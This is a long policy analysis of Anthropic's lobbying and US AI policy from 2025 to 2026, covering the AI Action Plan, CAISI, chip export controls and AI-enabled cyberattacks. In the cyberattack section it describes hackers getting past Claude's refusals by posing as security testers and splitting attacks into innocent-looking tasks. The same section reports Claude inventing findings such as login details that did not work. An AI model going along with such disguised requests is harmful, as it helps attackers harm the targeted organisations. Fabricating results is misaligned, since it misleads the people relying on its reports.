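| Anthropic's request | In the plan | OpenAI | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI Safety Institute and develop national security tests | Adopted, under a new name | Yes | Yes |
| Require testing if the evidence warrants it | Ignored | No | No |
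| Tighten export controls on chips | Partly adopted, mainly through enforcement | Partly | Yes |
| Share threat intelligence with AI laboratories | Partly adopted | Yes | No |
| Track foreign AI projects | Adopted | Yes | Yes |
| Set security standards for AI data centres | Partly adopted, for military and intelligence use | Partly | Yes |
| Study the control of highly agentic models | Ignored, but with related research | No | Partly |
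| Add 50 gigawatts of power by 2027 | Partly adopted, without a target | Partly | Partly |
| Use AI throughout the government | Adopted | Yes | Partly |
| Monitor economic effects | Partly adopted | No | No |
| Encourage companies to disclose safety practices | Ignored | Partly | No |

The plan gave the job of testing frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name of the AI Safety Institute. CAISI would work "in partnership with" developers, so a company could decline to be tested. The plan comes closest to compulsion when it suggests that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

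The White House also justified testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so their risks are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this reasoning, testing an American model is partly a way to gather intelligence about future Chinese ones. The test could also reveal a danger at home, but an official who mainly wants a preview of foreign capabilities has no particular reason to stop an American company from releasing the model.

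The White House told defence and intelligence agencies to help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and disloyal employees. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats, but this was meant for operators of critical infrastructure generally. Anthropic had suggested using federal contracts to reward good security. The White House instead proposed a new rule that the government contract only with large language model developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

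On energy, the plan includes faster permits, data centres on federal land and grid improvements, but no target in gigawatts. On economic effects, it directs statistical agencies to study AI's impact on jobs using data they already collect, and it creates a research hub in the Labor Department. It does not include Anthropic's proposed survey questions or work on the tax base.

Anthropic's submission does not include two of the plan's most useful items for reducing catastrophic risk: screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a research programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, led by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. The White House wanted this research because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The research could also help prevent loss of control, because researchers who understand why a model acts as it does are more likely to notice dangerous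 goals.

### How much credit Anthropic can take

Anthropic wrote in July that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. Many do resemble it, but most of those had other supporters. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reviewed the submissions and found that energy, export controls, domestic AI adoption and national security recurred as themes. Trump had also made energy supply a priority from his first day in office, as Anthropic acknowledged in March.

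The survival of the AI Safety Institute is the most plausible success that Anthropic shared with other organizations. Trump had just revoked Biden's AI order and might well have closed an office associated with it. Anthropic asked him to preserve the institute, and OpenAI and the Institute for Progress wanted to build on it. TechTarget reported that another think tank wanted to keep the institute but change its focus. This agreement probably had more influence than any single company's request.

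Economic monitoring is a possible exception, since neither of the other two submissions asked for it. But many other organisations sent suggestions, and the plan lacks the details that would point to Anthropic as the source. The White House left out the requests most specific to Anthropic's concern about its own industry, which were on compulsory testing, highly agentic models and disclosure.

The plan's treatment of state laws clearly did not come from Anthropic. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. It also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. According to Just Security, Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, were among those who had complained about differing state rules. A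 moratorium on state AI laws had just failed in Congress, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded mostly positively on the day the plan came out. It praised the faster permits for data centres and power, the wider federal use of AI, and CAISI's role in testing models. It called the plan's attention to misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" and singled out the research on interpretability and control. Others concerned about AI risk also liked parts of the plan. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, praised the sections on interpretability and evaluations, and researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute, welcomed those on incident response and secure data centres.

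Anthropic disagreed with the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It also regretted that the AI Action Plan had no transparency requirements for developers, and pointed to its own proposal for them. This was a return to its October 2024 position. Anthropic now wrote that leading developers should meet public, verifiable standards for managing the "catastrophic risks posed by their systems", a phrase that would have been out of place in the March submission.

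The company's third objection was to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which it considered "too blunt an instrument". It shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of burdensome rules and preferred a single national standard, but it opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, whereas Anthropic wanted a federal duty in place before any such relief.

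Anthropic sometimes praised broader measures than it had requested. In March, it had asked the government to remove barriers to AI use within federal agencies. In July, it welcomed a White House plan to look for any federal regulation that hinders AI innovation, describing the plan as closely aligned with its priorities. Such a broad search could also identify safety rules, although very few federal ones applied to frontier developers at the time.

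### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Some measures that Anthropic and the White House agreed on have since advanced. According to a letter from OpenAI (2025), the Energy Department took steps in October 2025 to streamline state-by-state processes that slow the building of energy infrastructure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported that Congress also raised BIS's budget by 25%, to $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Neither step requires AI developers to examine their models.

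CAISI has had a harder time. Its new name dropped the word "safety", and its work has since been described in terms of competition. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre:

- the spread of AI through the American economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- strategic competition between the United States and China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

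Nothing on the slide's list suggests that the centre began as a safety institute. A short list does not cover everything an office does, though, and secure deployment could well include testing for dangerous capabilities.

CAISI's budget is small. The agreement for fiscal year 2026 provides "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ, a newsletter on federal spending. In April 2026, members of the House asked for full funding of that work in fiscal year 2027, arguing in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that testing and interpretability research were critical to keeping America's "edge" in AI.

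The administration has also asked for more money. In budget slides from June 2026, NIST (2026) proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while cutting its laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. One purpose it gave for the increase was America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The competition argument may therefore help secure funding for testing, but officials could also use it to justify spending the money on promoting American AI instead.

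The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported in July. The head of NIST has since been acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

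In autumn 2026, the office got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) links the change to an executive order he issued in September. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

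The White House has meanwhile taken closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

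Critics of the move fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Defenders think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The Institute for Progress made a similar argument in March 2025, when it proposed that the AI Safety Institute report directly to senior national security officials. A warning is more likely to lead to action if it reaches someone with power, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened it unless the centre publishes its results.

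On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre.

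## Limits on chip sales to China

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to tighten export controls on chips. Most of its requests at the time were for work by federal agencies, but this one concerned rules that are already binding law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tighten them without waiting for Congress, and anyone who wilfully breaks them can face up to 20 years in prison.

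Under the chip controls, companies need a licence from BIS to send the chips it lists to certain countries, including China. BIS can refuse a licence, grant it or grant it with conditions. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that provision, the rules would have a large gap, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan.

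### Why Anthropic singled out the H20

BIS decides which chips to list mainly by a score for computing power. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Since late 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a licence for China, and a second limit, on computing power relative to chip area, covers some slower chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to fall below both limits.

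The table compares the published specifications of the H20 and two stronger Nvidia chips. For years, the H100 was the standard chip for training frontier models. The H200 is an H100 with better memory.

| Chip | Speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) | BIS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | about 2,400 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | about 15,800 |
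| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | about 15,800 |

Training a language model depends mostly on arithmetic speed, and it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100. Generating text depends more on memory speed, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each one. If the weights fill 70 billion bytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could generate text slightly faster for a single user. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

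Fast generation is also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write many attempts at a problem, which can take up much of the computing, then scores them and adjusts the model towards the better ones. In its March submission, Anthropic accepted that the H20 was less powerful for initial training but asked the government to control its export because it was very good at generating text.

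This point was technically sound. BIS had settled on its score when developers were getting most of their gains from larger training runs. By early 2025, developers had used reinforcement learning to produce a new kind of model, including DeepSeek's R1, that works through a problem at length before answering. Memory bandwidth, which the score ignored, had started to matter more because of these models.

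### The Diffusion Rule

The H20 was a gap in the controls on China itself. Chips could also reach China through other countries, and the Biden administration tried to stop this with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which it published days before leaving office in January 2025. The rule also covered some model weights. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1 consisted of close allies, which faced few restrictions.
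- Tier 2 included most other countries. Each could generally import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, with more for approved data centre operators.
- Tier 3 consisted of adversaries such as China, which faced strict controls.

Anthropic supported the rule and wanted to strengthen it. In a comment to the Commerce Department, which it summarised in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it asked for more enforcement money for BIS. It also proposed loosening the rule for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres, letting them buy more chips if their governments signed agreements against smuggling.

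Anthropic's third request concerned small orders. A buyer in a Tier 2 country could get up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's cap. Anthropic valued such an order at about $40 million and warned that smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit. The limit applied to each recipient over a calendar year, so a smuggler would have needed more than one company to get around it, and Anthropic said Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. Five such companies could have bought about 8,500 chips, worth around $200 million, without any official reviewing the sales. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips closely related to the H100, a number that two orders would have covered.

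A lower limit would also have had drawbacks. Tier 2 included India, Switzerland and Poland, where universities and ordinary companies would have needed licences for smaller purchases. BIS would have had more applications to review, which may be one reason Anthropic combined this request with one for more funding.

The rest of the comment is about America's lead in compute. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training could cost ten times as much in countries using older chips as in those with the best American technology. It assumed that computing power would double every two years. At that rate a tenfold gap takes between six and seven years to open, so the figure fits a country limited to chips from around 2020. China had legally bought newer chips from Nvidia, and Chinese companies were making their own, so the tenfold figure was closer to a worst case for China than to a central forecast.

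Anthropic cited DeepSeek's progress as evidence that strong controls were needed, and DeepSeek's complaints about chip shortages as evidence that controls were working. Both claims can be true, particularly since Anthropic thought DeepSeek had used chips bought before the controls took effect. But the argument is hard to test, because both a rival's success and its difficulties count in favour of controls.

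### "Tall tales"

Anthropic argued that chip smuggling was a serious problem, citing documented cases involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It said smugglers had hidden processors in fake pregnancy bellies and packed chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these details as "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive equipment, and said American firms should concentrate on innovation. Nvidia also said that half of the world's AI researchers were in China, and argued that the United States could not win in AI by manipulating regulators.

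Both smuggling stories came from real customs cases, but they were poor examples. The woman with the false belly was carrying ordinary Intel processors, and the lobster shipment contained old graphics cards. Nvidia was right that nobody supplies a data centre this way, but Anthropic was right on the larger question of whether chips were being smuggled into China. Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied this until the Justice Department brought charges in 2025, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In December 2026, Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

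Nvidia also argues, more plausibly, that blocking sales of American chips gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, whose products improve as sales grow. The United States might then lose a market and face a stronger competitor. How soon that happens depends largely on whether China can make advanced chips in large numbers, which explains why the campaign for chip controls later turned to the machines that make them.

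### From banning the H20 to approving the H200

On 9 April 2025, before Anthropic filed its comment, US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Anthropic had asked for this restriction a month earlier, but it deserves little of the credit because the leaders of the House select committee on China had already asked for it in January.

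On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the second tier. Anthropic had warned that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the deadline and that a pause would encourage more stockpiling.

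In July, the administration also reversed its decision on the H20, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant its licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales, arguing that chips well below America's best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. But sales stayed low because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

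The administration made a much bigger concession in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which the government had blocked eight months earlier. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute the decision to months of lobbying by Huang. On the day Trump announced it, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s out of the country.

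Amodei called the decision "crazy" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is strained because the H200, unlike a nuclear weapon, has many commercial uses. It makes more sense given his forecast that AI systems may soon match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, since a country with enough chips could then run a very large number of these systems. Someone who expects slower progress has much less reason to accept the comparison.

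BIS began to approve H200 sales case by case. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. That is more than seventeen times what the Diffusion Rule would normally have allowed a Tier 2 country over three years, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ in power. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies.

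None of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. The company had said the licences attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). China therefore received far fewer chips than American policy allowed, and BIS refusals were not the reason.

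### Three bills

These reversals showed how easily an administration can change export controls. Three bills in Congress would write parts of the policy into law. One of them, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025, before the administration changed its mind about the H20. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three in the first half of 2026. In July, Senate negotiators put them into a package of amendments to the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy.

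The AI OVERWATCH Act, led in the Senate by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would ban the sale of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other "countries of concern". The ban originally ran for two years, but was 18 months in the Senate package, according to a news report republished by Banks's office (2026). Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg reporting.

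The bill is less strict than it sounds, because the government was already not allowing Blackwell sales to China. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's office presented the measure as codifying Trump's existing restrictions. The H200, the chip that prompted Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons, would still be available under licence. Congress could try to stop a particular sale, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto if the president wanted the sale to go ahead. The main gain is that the Blackwell restrictions would be harder to reverse, since an administration could not approve exports on its own while the ban lasted.

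The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. Exporters would have to report chips that had gone missing from their intended location or showed signs of tampering. The House committee approved its version 42 to 0.

The committee's text left the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. A signal that confirms a chip's approximate location would qualify, and so would periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a data centre could prepare for a periodic inspection by moving the evidence, and that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. The bill's effect would depend heavily on officials, since a department that wanted to please exporters could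 choose a weak mechanism and still comply.

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsors the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. Nvidia never put this in writing, but in December 2025 it announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

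The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. The most advanced machines come from allied countries, especially ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so American controls alone leave Chinese factories with other suppliers. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to their companies. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. Negotiators have since softened the bill so that servicing machines already in China would require American permission instead of being banned.

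### Anthropic leaves its trade association

On 3 September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, led a group of business organisations in asking Congress to remove all three bills from the defence package. They argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would make foreign customers stop trusting it. ITI also called 18 months "an eternity" for the AI OVERWATCH restrictions.

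Anthropic was a member of ITI and supported the bills. Five days after the letter, Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic was leaving ITI over the group's efforts to block the bills. ITI confirmed the reason and said its members broadly agreed that the bills would undermine American technology.

ITI's concern about trust has some basis. A foreign government might reasonably hesitate to build its AI industry on chips that report their location to the US government, and China would gladly offer an alternative. But the three bills make more sense together, because the alternative is attractive only if Chinese companies can supply enough good chips, and the MATCH Act is meant to prevent that.

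Anthropic had allies outside the technology industry. Conservative groups such as Heritage Action supported the bills, and so did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for rules on AI companies. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco praised the package on that group's behalf for protecting "America's competitive edge in AI", and the group's case for it had little to do with dangerous models.

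### The Nvidia scandal and the rule on remote access

The US government has investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer, helped China obtain restricted chips.

The scandal drew attention to a gap that neither the H20 restriction nor the H200 licences addressed. Export controls traditionally apply when goods move or change hands, but a Chinese developer can rent time on chips in Malaysia and train a model on them without importing anything. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described Chinese AI companies trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared the scandal would lead Washington to restrict such rentals.

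On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Companies that sell or operate the hardware are therefore responsible for complying, and they now need to know who their customers are and how much computing power those customers use.

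The rule may do more to slow Chinese developers than anything BIS did about the H20, because data centres abroad can rent them chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. But the Commerce Department can amend or withdraw the rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department firmer powers to stop such rentals, and negotiators have added language on them to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

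### The defence bill in December 2026

None of the three chip bills had become law by 5 December 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats voted that month against starting debate, mainly because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. House and Senate leaders then had to negotiate a final package.

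The last important obstacle was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which has authority over export controls. He first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Bloomberg expected the defense bill's text within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it. With Scott's support, the chip measures are likely to become law, but negotiators could still change their terms.

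Scott gave his support shortly before his committee questioned Huang in public. By then Nvidia had changed its approach, announcing that week that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its tracking software. At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his legislation and expressed surprise that Huang now seemed to support it. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

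The senators' reasons had very little to do with the safety of AI models. Scott spoke of a race to "control machine intelligence" that the country must not lose. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wants to rein in AI development at home, but she said that whatever people thought about AI regulation, nobody wanted the Chinese military to use American technology against the United States. Both statements appear in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Chip controls can unite people who disagree about regulating AI because they can support the controls without resolving that disagreement.

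### What the controls require of AI developers

Anthropic has obtained some of the strongest legal measures it has asked for on any issue in the area of chip controls. The remote-access rule is in force, and companies that break it risk prosecution. If the defence bill passes, chip makers will have to track their exports, and foreign toolmakers may have to turn away Chinese customers. Chinese developers will find it harder and more expensive to get compute.

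All of these are competition measures, because they give American AI developers no new duties to examine their own models and control chips based on who receives them. What the recipient intends to train makes almost no difference. A hospital in Shanghai may need a licence for hardware that a reckless laboratory in California can buy freely.

Limits on chip sales to China could still affect catastrophic risk indirectly, by lengthening the American lead and by improving records of where advanced chips are. Those records could help a future government find unusually large training runs and check whether the developers had tested their models. But Congress would have to pass a separate law to require those tests.

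### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic stands to gain from the controls in at least two ways. They hold back Chinese developers, whose cheaper models compete with Claude, and they leave more chips for American buyers. The GAIN AI Act, an earlier proposal by Banks, would have required chip makers to serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop it from the defence bill in 2025. Anthropic also has few Chinese sales to lose, because it does not offer Claude in China.

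Self-interest alone does not explain Anthropic's position very well. OpenAI and Google compete with the same Chinese developers and need the same chips, but neither left ITI over the letter. They may have had other reasons to stay, and membership does not prove that either opposes every bill. Anthropic's interest in hardware controls also predates most of this competition. In July 2023, when Amodei asked senators to secure the chip supply chain, DeepSeek had just been founded.

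Leaving a trade association probably did Anthropic little harm, since it can lobby Congress by itself. Criticising Nvidia was riskier, because in November 2025 Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had in turn committed to buying large amounts of computing that runs on Nvidia chips. Two months later, Amodei publicly condemned the sales that Huang had spent much of 2025 trying to secure. This suggests that Anthropic was not thinking only about its next supply contract.

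These facts suggest that Anthropic believes what it says about chips, but they don't make its factual claims more reliable. It was right about smuggling and had a good argument about the H20, but its tenfold cost estimate depended on generous assumptions. These facts also don't show that Anthropic would accept costly rules for itself, because every measure here burdens someone else. Curi points out that Anthropic has also disagreed with OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation. That is better evidence of its motives, because those laws would bind Anthropic too.

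## Cyberattacks and the voluntary testing order of June 2026

The argument for chip controls depends on a forecast of what China might do with powerful AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had already used Claude to break into other organisations' computers.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs with little supervision, to target roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

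Claude is trained to refuse such work, so the hackers disguised it. They said they worked for security firms testing a client's defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A person chose the targets and Claude searched them for weaknesses. A person then decided whether to break in and, later, which data to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure reflects the amount of work more than its importance. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, but the operator used those minutes to approve the attack. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

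### How security researchers received the report

Many security researchers were sceptical. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help defenders recognise an attacker. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe the hackers had got AI models to do things that nobody else could get them to do.

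Others thought that AI agents could not yet complete long tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* collects several of these objections and a statement from China's Foreign Ministry that the country does not support hacking.

Some of this criticism is compatible with what Anthropic wrote. The company acknowledged that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and it later told Congress that they had used no fundamentally new techniques. If its account is right, the operation was new mainly in how much labour it saved. Anthropic preliminarily estimated that Claude, with one person in charge, had done the work of a ten-person team.

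The missing indicators are a more serious problem. Anthropic said it had shared them with partners, including other AI developers, but that does not let independent researchers check its account. Its attribution to China rested partly on technical evidence that it left out of the report. It also noted that the hackers kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

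### How legislators used it

Two weeks after the report came out, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited Amodei to testify. In its letter, the committee treated the incident as proof of what a well-resourced state group could do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". It proposed no rules for AI developers. On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), who are from different parties, cited the report in a letter urging the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to keep coordinating with Congress and other agencies.

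Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, used the case the same day to argue for chip controls. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said senators should remember one point above all, that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor they could control. He also suggested restricting Chinese companies' access to American frontier models. That proposal fits the incident better, because the hackers used an American model and did not need to train their own.

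Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, appeared at the House hearing on 17 December. The record, published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that he made three main requests:

- The government should test models quickly for abilities that matter to national security, and Congress should write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, into law.
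- AI developers and the government should have better channels for sharing intelligence about threats.
- Industry should put capable models into the hands of defenders.

In his written statement, Graham also recommended "light-touch" transparency standards for the largest developers and gave a new argument for chip controls. He wrote that China's hackers had used Claude because export controls had kept Chinese developers from building anything as good, and that Anthropic could catch them because they were using its systems. This is plausible, but the same facts also support domestic regulation, because the hackers had got past an American company's safeguards and no federal law set a standard for those safeguards.

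The legislators mostly discussed China and the government's own defences. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted federal agencies to protect their networks faster, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025). Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said oversight was "not about slowing innovation". Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, criticised Trump's decision to allow advanced chip sales to China and asked Congress to extend a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Afterwards, Axios reported that Ogles's subcommittee might form a working group.

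### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find security flaws unknown to the software's developers and work out how to exploit them, in most cases without human guidance. Anthropic judged that AI could now outperform all but the most skilled people at this work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

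This evidence was much easier to check than the espionage report. Developers had already fixed the flaws in the three examples, so outsiders could examine them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match what the company had in April.

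Anthropic withheld the model because attackers could use the same skill as defenders, and because the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Claude model first. In the meantime, it hoped defenders could fix important software before other developers built models with similar abilities.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By the start of June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

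Anthropic told the government about the model. The company described the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", although such a lead would do little against criminals.

On 30 April, the administration blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access, according to the law firm Jones Walker. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, but officials did not scrutinise the expansion of OpenAI's access programme in the same way. The White House was therefore already controlling access to one model but had no general rules for deciding which models to control.

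### The order Trump did not sign

Officials disagreed about what those rules should be. In mid-May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the tests, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos Preview.

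The resulting draft order was much milder than Hassett's idea. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported this.

Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead, adding that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

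News organisations reported several explanations:

- David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called him to object. Sacks feared that voluntary review would work like a licensing system in practice, slow American companies down and help China. He also thought a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Days earlier, he had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan.
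- Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, made similar calls, according to Kahn.
- Several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, according to people quoted in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

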